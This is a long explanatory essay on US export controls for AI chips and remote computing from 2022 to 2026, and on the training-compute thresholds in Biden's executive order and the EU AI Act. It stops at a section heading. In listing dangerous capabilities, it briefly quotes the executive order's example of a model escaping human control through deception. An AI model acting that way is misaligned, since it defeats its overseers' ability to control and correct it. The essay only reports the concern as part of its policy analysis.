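Chips work faster on shorter numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, which roughly cancels that advantage. The H200 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same for both. On the 64-bit numbers that physicists often need, it does only about 34 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 2,200. The rules use whichever format gives the highest TPP. The measure the US government adopted for supercomputers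 in 2006 counts only operations on 64-bit or longer numbers, so it leaves out most of what an AI chip is good at.

Like the old MTOPS rating, TPP is a theoretical peak and does not reflect how quickly a chip exchanges data with other chips or with its own memory. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging intermediate results, so slow links leave chips idle. Memory speed matters most for inference, or running a finished model. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new word, so one with slow memory spends much of its time waiting.

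### Chips built to fit under the threshold

In October 2022 BIS added entries to its control list for fast chips and for computers containing them, and both took effect on 21 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. The rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, required a licence to export a chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP), as BIS later named the figure, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, had a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 GB/s.

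The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by weakening a chip on one. By November 2022 the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the same limit on its links. The H800 needed no licence, although its TPP of 15,832 was more than three times the threshold. Good engineers could work around the slow links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of the time.

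BIS dropped link speed from the test a year after introducing it. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which has the same main title as the first rule, required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, however slow its links. The A800 and H800 therefore needed licences. The rule also covered smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without the density test, a designer could have avoided the licence requirement by dividing a controlled chip into three. For example, three chips of 250 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 1,600, together reach 4,800, but each has a density of 6.4 and so needed a licence.

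BIS also set a band of weaker data-centre chips below these levels, which companies could sell to China after notifying the government. The band began at a TPP of 2,400 for most chips and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside the band. Its arithmetic was 85 percent slower than the H100's, but its memory was faster, at 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. The 2023 rule did not count memory speed, so Chinese companies could freely buy a chip that was poor for training but very good for inference.

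| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory (GB/s) | Sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence needed; easier review from January 2026 |
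| B200 | about 40,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |

### Country quotas that BIS never enforced

A threshold for single chips does not limit how many chips accumulate in one place. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, which tried to address this. The rule required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). It also controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of some very large models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presented the changes as necessary for national security and foreign policy.

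The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Tier 1 was the US and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose companies could get chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, for which BIS would deny licences by default. Tier 2 was everyone else, including India, Brazil and Poland.

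Each tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP, equal to about 49,900 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each. A country could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances. BIS would presume approval until the quota ran out and then refuse every application. Under a licence exception, a single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s. Large American cloud companies could apply for a status that freed them from the quotas, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the US and no more than 7 percent in any one tier 2 country.

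A quota set in TPP allows fewer chips as chips get faster. At the B200's speed, 790 million TPP is fewer than 20,000 chips. A quota counted in chips would have let countries import far more computing power with each new generation, so BIS's choice of unit was sensible if the aim was to limit computing power.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS had no replacement ready, and the rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

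### The H20 restricted and released, 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the company said officials had assured it they would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

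The chip did not change between April and July. The restriction had a reasonable technical basis, since the 2023 rule had overlooked memory speed. But BIS imposed it in a letter to one company, without publishing a new threshold for others to read and comment on. That let officials act quickly and bargain the restriction away just as quickly.

### January 2026: the same licence, a different review

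Export controls include licence requirements, which set when a company must ask permission, and review policies, which set how officials treat the request. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to ship advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, so companies had little reason to apply. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government. BIS implemented this through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January.

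Under the new policy, officials consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 (15,832 and 4,800 GB/s) qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X (about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s) barely does. BIS names both chips as examples, and officials appear to have set the limits to fit products already on the market, as they did in 1999 when they raised the supercomputer threshold to fit an eight-processor server.

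The H200 remained a controlled chip after the change. The licence threshold is still 4,800 TPP, and the H200 has more than three times that, so Nvidia still needs a licence for every sale to China, which BIS can refuse. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, though one application can cover many chips.

Covington (2026), in a note to clients, counts nine certifications an applicant must provide. The chip must already be on sale in the US, so new models built for China to fit the limits do not qualify. Sales to China must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must name any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

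An exporter's shipments of a chip model to China and Macau are capped at 50 percent of its shipments of that model to American customers. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send 500,000 to China, about ten times the number that a tier 2 country could have imported under the Diffusion Rule's basic quota. The cap therefore rises as a chip becomes more ordinary in the US, without any new decision by BIS about what Chinese users might do with it.

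The new policy covers only exports from the US, but most of these chips are made in Taiwan. A shipment from Taiwan straight to China still faces a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to pass through the US for testing, and Covington notes that they would presumably be subject to the 25 percent import tariff that Trump imposed on 14 January. This appears to be how the government collects its share.

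According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the relief also depends on where the buyer is. A Chinese company in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial. This makes sense as a precaution against diversion, since BIS attached its screening and reporting conditions to buyers in China, though it looks backwards for a policy meant to keep computing out of China.

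Beijing may have limited the new policy's effect more than the conditions did. Covington wrote in January that Chinese officials had reportedly told several companies they would not approve H200 imports, except for purposes such as university research.

### A gap for foreign subsidiaries

The 2023 rule had also required a licence for sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the company operated. The Diffusion Rule then required a licence for sales to every country. After the government said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some people wondered whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too, an ambiguity that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes to the government's retreat.

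BIS (2026) closed it with guidance issued on 31 May. BIS reasoned that the duty was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had left the duty in place. Data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.

By then a year had passed. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one person in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap. One anonymous source is weak evidence for that figure. The extent of the legal gap is also doubtful. Covington had told its clients in January that officials were still enforcing the duty, and Nvidia said the Commerce Department had informed it of the requirement by letter. At least some sellers knew the rule, so much of the problem was probably a lack of enforcement.

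Officials unintentionally relaxed the control on Chinese subsidiaries. They stopped enforcing a broad rule they disliked, which created doubt about a narrower one they wanted to keep.

### From selling chips to renting them out

BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results of the computation. A company in Beijing that could not buy an H200 could therefore rent a thousand of them in Malaysia.

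The January conditions on remote users were an early sign that BIS was changing its mind, as Morgan Lewis noticed at the time. The full change came with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In announcing it, BIS (2026) said that its aim was to bring protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster sets out its main provisions:

- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total.
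- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- BIS formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and restores the licence duties for the groups of countries that needed one before it.

BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule. One is a licence exception for companies that manufacture or store the chips. The other extends US jurisdiction to chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going. Without it, much of the new rule would have little force over chips from Taiwan.

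Legally, the rule is still a control on chips. BIS did not treat remote access as an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule that way. The duty applies to the export, re-export or transfer of a chip when the supplier knows what the data centre will do with it. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the duty simply by not asking.

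In practice the rule covers renting out chips. It applies when an operator starts serving Chinese customers with chips it bought for another purpose, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply, which is how satellites were treated in 2014.

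The control exempts recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The same chips in the same building can therefore be controlled or exempt depending on what the customer runs on them, just as the EU's list of high-risk uses classifies AI by what it is used for.

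In 2022 the controls covered chips with certain specifications going to China. In 2023 BIS added a test based on the nationality of the buyer's parent company, and in the Diffusion Rule it tried to limit the total computing power in a country. The November 2026 rule limits the computing power that certain companies can use, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. Each change was a response to a way around the previous rule, and each required suppliers to find out something harder to check. A customs officer can read a chip's model number, but who uses a data centre in Johor is known mainly to its operator.

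### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The new limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each. Suppose a Japanese company with 2,000 H200s in Osaka rents 700 of them to a Chinese developer. Those chips total about 11.1 million TPP, under the limit. If it rents out 800, the total is about 12.7 million and its supplier needs a licence. Renting out 400 in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo also exceeds the limit if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning that they share resources and work as a single whole. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for comment, and suggests that operators consider keeping computers for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

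The limit is low enough to affect the training of large models. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32.4 million, 2.7 times the new limit. A cluster at the limit can do at most 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. At that peak rate, which real clusters fall well short of, it would complete about 5.8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a little over half the training compute at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

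A limit for each data centre works better for restricting training than inference, because training chips have to be close together and tightly connected, while a company can easily spread inference over several unrelated sites. For example, a Chinese developer could rent 700 H200s from each of five operators and serve its customers from all of them. This difference is consistent with the rule's stated purpose, which *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes as making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training home and run inference overseas.

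The limit will also become stricter as chips get faster. It equals about 2,400 A100s, but only 758 H200s or 300 B200s. A Chinese retailer that rents a few hundred chips for ordinary business software could exceed it within a few years just because its supplier replaced old hardware. Whether BIS should then raise the number depends on what it is trying to limit. If it wants to prevent the training of models with a certain ability, and developers learn to train them with less computing, a fixed number may be too high.

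### Security, markets and Chinese supply

Supporters of the November rule argue that the earlier controls restricted chip exports but still let Chinese firms use the chips remotely. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that China could "access our tech through the cloud", and the House passed his bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, has also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. The investigations were still open in mid-November.

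The best available estimate of how many restricted chips reached China comes from SemiAnalysis, which says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, as AIAIAI.FYI reports. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. The conversion is crude, and smuggling is hard to count, but even half that number would mean that the controls were failing to stop a large flow of chips, and that Chinese companies still wanted American chips enough to take legal risks and presumably pay extra for them.

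Chip makers have argued that the controls hurt American companies and help Chinese ones. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. On this view, every Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia becomes a customer for Huawei, which uses the money to improve its own chips. American computer makers made much the same argument in the 1990s, although auditors found few foreign suppliers at the time.

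Huawei now has a competing chip, the Ascend 910C, with a TPP of around 12,500, more than twice the American licensing threshold of 4,800. The threshold therefore no longer marks a level of performance that Chinese companies cannot reach, but their supply of chips has been limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, their combined TPP would be about 2.5 billion. The same number of chips as fast as the H200 would total 3.2 billion, and 200,000 is the low end of the "hundreds of thousands" that supposedly went to Chinese subsidiaries. Huawei has probably expanded production since then, so this comparison fits 2025 better than late 2026.

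These figures support the officials on one point, that limits on total computing power can slow Chinese developers as long as China is short of good chips, even though limits on the speed of each chip no longer withhold anything new from them. The chip makers' long-run forecast could still be right. Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s fits their view that the controls pushed China to rely on its own industry. But it also weakens the case for their main remedy, because Washington cannot keep Chinese developers on American hardware by allowing sales that Beijing blocks.

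Some critics want tighter rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said in May that the guidance on subsidiaries had left another gap open. He argued that factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan no longer had to take extra care to check that the advanced chips they made were not for Chinese shell companies. The November rule partly addresses his concern by narrowing the ways a factory can show that a chip from a designer without BIS approval falls outside the controls.

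Other critics object to how the government made the November rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before in the fellow's experience. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. BIS also put the rule into force before taking public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have clear reason to complain.

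The immediate burden falls on cloud companies and the five countries. SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by early December, though some may go ahead once operators obtain licences. BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". All five were in tier 2 of the Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had refused to enforce. They now face licensing without the guaranteed quotas that tier 2 would have given them. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

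## Drawing a line by training compute, 2023 to January 2025

Export controls on chips limit the hardware that AI developers can buy. From October 2023, American and European lawmakers also wrote rules for the models, and had to decide which were dangerous enough to include. They worried about what a model could do, such as helping someone make a weapon, but their rules depended mostly on how many arithmetic operations went into training it.

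### A definition about abilities and a duty about numbers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model with all of these features:

- Its developers trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting missing parts of its own training data.
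- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the nation's economic security, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and escaping human control through deception. Safeguards did not affect the classification, so a chatbot that refused to discuss nerve agents still met the definition if it had the underlying knowledge.

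Since a company can test a model's abilities only after training it, the order attached its main duty to "potential" dual-use foundation models. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. They had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected both from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Commerce was supposed to define which models and computing clusters this covered and to update the definition regularly. Until it did, these interim numbers applied:

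| What a company had to report | Interim threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The cluster threshold picked out sites that could train a reportable model in about five weeks. A cluster running at the threshold speed of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, but real clusters often manage only about a third of their peak speed.

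The thresholds matched the definition less closely. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and found that it could guide a novice through making a pathogen would have had nothing to report under the interim thresholds, even though the model met the definition. A company that trained a harmless model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had to report it.

The biological threshold departed even further from the definition. A model trained only on protein or DNA sequences has not seen broad data and has few uses outside biology, so it hardly counts as a dual-use foundation model. Yet the order required reports on such models at a thousandth of the usual compute threshold. The drafters evidently cared more about the danger than about consistency. That seems right, since biological models are much smaller than general ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models,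 estimated that the Chinese company BioMap had already used about 6 × 10^23 operations to train a protein model it described in 2023.

Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. The interim test covered only models trained both with more than 10^26 operations and on a cluster above the threshold. A foreign developer could have avoided being reported by renting a cluster half that size for twice as long. The chip rule of October 2022 had the same weakness, and Nvidia was already selling chips that exploited it.

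### Why compute seemed a reasonable measure

The order does not explain why it uses training compute. In January 2025, when BIS used the same 10^26 threshold in an export control, it called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited evidence that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the amount of computation. Researchers disagreed about whether more parameters or more data helped more, but they generally agreed that more computation produces a better model if the model's basic design, or architecture, stays the same.

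That condition matters because developers keep improving their designs and training methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model over time. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them. The proxy was most defensible for ranking models built in similar ways during the same period.

### How to estimate training compute

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. One H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so together the chips can do about 1.98 × 10^19. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, which gives a theoretical total of 1.54 × 10^26 operations.

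The chips will not run at their peak speed. The share of peak speed they reach is called utilisation, and 30 to 50 percent is common in large training runs. At 35 percent, the total is 1.54 × 10^26 × 0.35, or about 5.4 × 10^25. That is more than five times the EU's threshold and a little over half of the American one. Without the adjustment for utilisation, the model would wrongly be placed above both.

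The developer can measure utilisation, but outsiders have to guess it, and often the number of chips and the length of training too. In this example, 25 percent utilisation would give 3.8 × 10^25 and 50 percent would give 7.7 × 10^25. An outside estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which makes it hard for anyone else to prove that a company close to a threshold has crossed it.

A developer can also work out the total from the model itself. BIS's technical notes explain how, using a simple network with N parameters:

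1. To process one piece of training data, the network multiplies and adds once for each parameter, which takes 2N operations.
2. To work out how to adjust its parameters, it then runs the calculation backwards, which takes another 4N.
3. Each piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and training on D pieces takes 6ND.

For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a model with 600 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (6 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, or 5.4 × 10^25, the same as in the chip example. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those models N is the number of parameters used per token.

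Unlike TPP, these counts ignore the bit length of the numbers. This matters most for the cluster threshold, because an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s if the owner counts 16-bit operations, but only about 50,500 if it counts 8-bit ones. The order did not specify which to use, so the owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued that its cluster was above the threshold or below it.

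A regulator also has to decide which work counts as training. BIS counted fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, but not collecting and sorting the data. It also tried to stop companies from hiding computation in a second model. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data that another model had generated, the developer had to add the operations that produced the data. If that other model was also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

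For example, a company might spend 9 × 10^25 operations on a private model and then use its answers for 30 percent of the training of a smaller one, whose own training takes 2 × 10^25. That is far below the 10^26 threshold, but BIS's method brings the smaller model's total to at least 1.1 × 10^26. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain the law's aims, similarly include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the total.

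### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The AI Act has a class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts.

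A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). So the provider has to make the case for excluding a model above 10^25, while the Commission has to make the case for including one below it. Biden's interim thresholds had no such process for adding or exempting individual models.

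Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the opening criteria, and the list in the Act runs as follows:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- training compute, which the Commission can also infer from the cost, duration or energy use of the training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
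- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including how well it adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it can work and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it;
- the number of registered end-users.

Wide use is a reason to include a model, as with the high-risk list. The criteria on reach could cover a modest model that has become very common, although 10,000 businesses is a low threshold for any successful product.

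As Pinsent Masons points out, under the recitals a provider is expected to know in advance that its model will cross the threshold. The Act gives the provider two weeks from when it knows this to notify the Commission, so the deadline may fall well before training ends.

Legislators meant the 10^25 threshold to be updated. The recitals, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describe it as an "initial threshold", and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The European Commission explains that the threshold should continue "to single out the most advanced models". The EU thus wanted a category for the leading models of any given time but defined it with an absolute number, which officials would have to keep changing to match that aim.

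### A factor of ten

Neither law gives the reasoning behind its threshold. The best explanation is that the EU wanted to cover the strongest existing models, while the US wanted to be told about the next ones. Estimates of the computation used to train the leading models of the time support this.

| Model | Released or announced | Training compute (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
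| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | about 5 × 10^25 |

The figures for GPT-3 and PaLM are based on details their developers published. The other two are outside estimates by Epoch AI and are less certain.

When Biden signed the order, the largest known model had used about a fifth of the computing power that would trigger reporting. The order could still affect companies immediately because it covered planned training as well as finished models. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, three days after Google announced Gemini Ultra. They set a lower threshold, which GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra exceeded but almost no other model did. Under the American threshold, no known model would have fallen into the EU's category at first.

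BIS's later explanation of 10^26 fits this account. BIS wrote that controlling exports of weaker models would achieve nothing, because companies already stored them all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation, starting at 10^26, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The EU had no similar reason to look ahead, because a duty to test models for risks still serves its purpose once the models are widely available. But Biden's order created a reporting duty rather than an export control, so BIS's reasoning in 2025 is only indirect evidence of what the drafters had in mind in 2023.

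The tenfold gap was smaller than it looks, because training compute for the largest models had been growing about four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in around a year and a half. Both governments also chose round powers of ten, which suggests rough judgement more than precise calculation. Neither point settles whether the thresholds still covered the right models once developers passed them.

### An export control on model weights

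On 13 January 2025 BIS added the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 operations or more to its export control list, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The new entry was part of the Diffusion Rule, which also set the country quotas for chips. Trump revoked Biden's order a week later, but this did not remove the entry because the rule was a separate regulation.

Weights are much harder to control than chips, because anyone who gets a copy can duplicate it indefinitely and can strip out safeguards more easily than someone using the model through a website. BIS concluded that even one leak could do extreme and permanent harm, so it would deny by default any application to export weights outside the US and the 18 allied countries in tier 1. Companies based in those countries could store their own weights almost anywhere except China and other arms-embargoed places, if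 they met strict security requirements. The rule did not restrict using a model over the internet, so a bank in Brazil could still have used an American chatbot even if it could not get a copy of the weights.

BIS extended the control to foreign developers through their chips. It found that no one could train a model at this scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. Weights trained abroad on such chips therefore came under US export law even if the developer was also foreign. In the rule, reprinted in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS also warned American cloud companies that they risked assisting a violation if they helped a customer from outside the allied group train such a model without asking whether it planned to export the weights.

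The control did not apply to open-weight models. Biden's order had required Commerce to study them, and in a July 2024 report the department promised to keep monitoring their risks. BIS judged that their benefits outweighed those risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and thought the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. Small companies and independent safety researchers, who could not train such models themselves, depended on downloading them. Export law generally does not control published information anyway, and encryption code had gained similar treatment in 2000.

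The exemption could also raise the threshold for closed models. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download for free, so it exempted those as well. If a developer published a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models below 3 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. BIS would not lower the threshold when training methods improved, because it wanted companies to be able to rely on it.

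This was a more elegant answer to foreign availability than the supercomputer rule, under which a president had to raise the threshold and justify each increase to Congress. But it also gave anyone who published a strong model, including a Chinese company, a good deal of control over an American threshold. And it required someone to judge how capable the best open-weight model was, which a compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. BIS planned to compare models on widely used benchmarks and to get technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body.

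Companies could also use a certain amount of compute to privately fine-tune an open-weight model before the control could apply. This allowance was either a fixed number of operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. BIS gave the fixed number as 2 × 10^25 in its explanation and as 2.5 × 10^25 in the rule itself.

No company had to obtain a licence under ECCN 4E091, because the Trump administration gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The entry stayed on the control list until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the repealed provisions.

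The November rule included no replacement for the control on weights. Its limits on access to computing power do not address the leak of a finished American model, the danger BIS called extreme in January 2025.

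## How models overtook the compute thresholds, 2024 to 2026

In December 2023 EU negotiators settled on 10^25 training operations as the point above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Only a handful of known models had passed it by then, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33. The first model known to pass the American threshold of 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order that had set that threshold.

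More models crossed the compute thresholds mostly because training budgets grew while the thresholds stayed the same. Researchers also found better training methods, so models under the thresholds reached abilities that had once taken far more computation. Developers also learned to improve models in ways that a count of training operations misses or only partly includes, such as letting a finished model work longer on each question.

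### How many models have passed

The 33 models came from 12 developers, including the French company Mistral, the Chinese company ByteDance and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Epoch AI had precise estimates for only nine. For eight others it gave no figure, but inferred from each model's quality and its developer's hardware that training had probably taken more than 10^25 operations. Of the 25 models with a figure, nine were below 2 × 10^25. Epoch also listed 22 models that it thought were under the threshold, though it could not rule out that they were over it.

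Epoch AI estimated the undisclosed training compute of many closed models from their benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knew. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold, but the method's estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 put it above.

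Estimating compute from a model's performance can also give too high a figure when training methods improve. Inflection reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, or about 8.4 × 10^24 operations by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch still counted the model at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much.

A newer table from Epoch AI, with models up to June 2026, adds figures above 10^25 for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, bringing the number of models above that level to at least 36. But it has no compute figure for most of the closed models released in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch has also dropped an earlier estimate that put Claude Opus 4 above 10^26.

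That leaves two xAI models as the main public evidence for runs above 10^26. Epoch AI rates its estimate for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26, as precise. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, is the largest training run known to Epoch, but Epoch grades that estimate "speculative", meaning it could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. The real number of models above 10^26 is almost certainly higher than two. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected from past trends that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027. Nobody outside the companies can check that forecast, because the leading developers rarely publish their compute figures.

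### Bigger budgets

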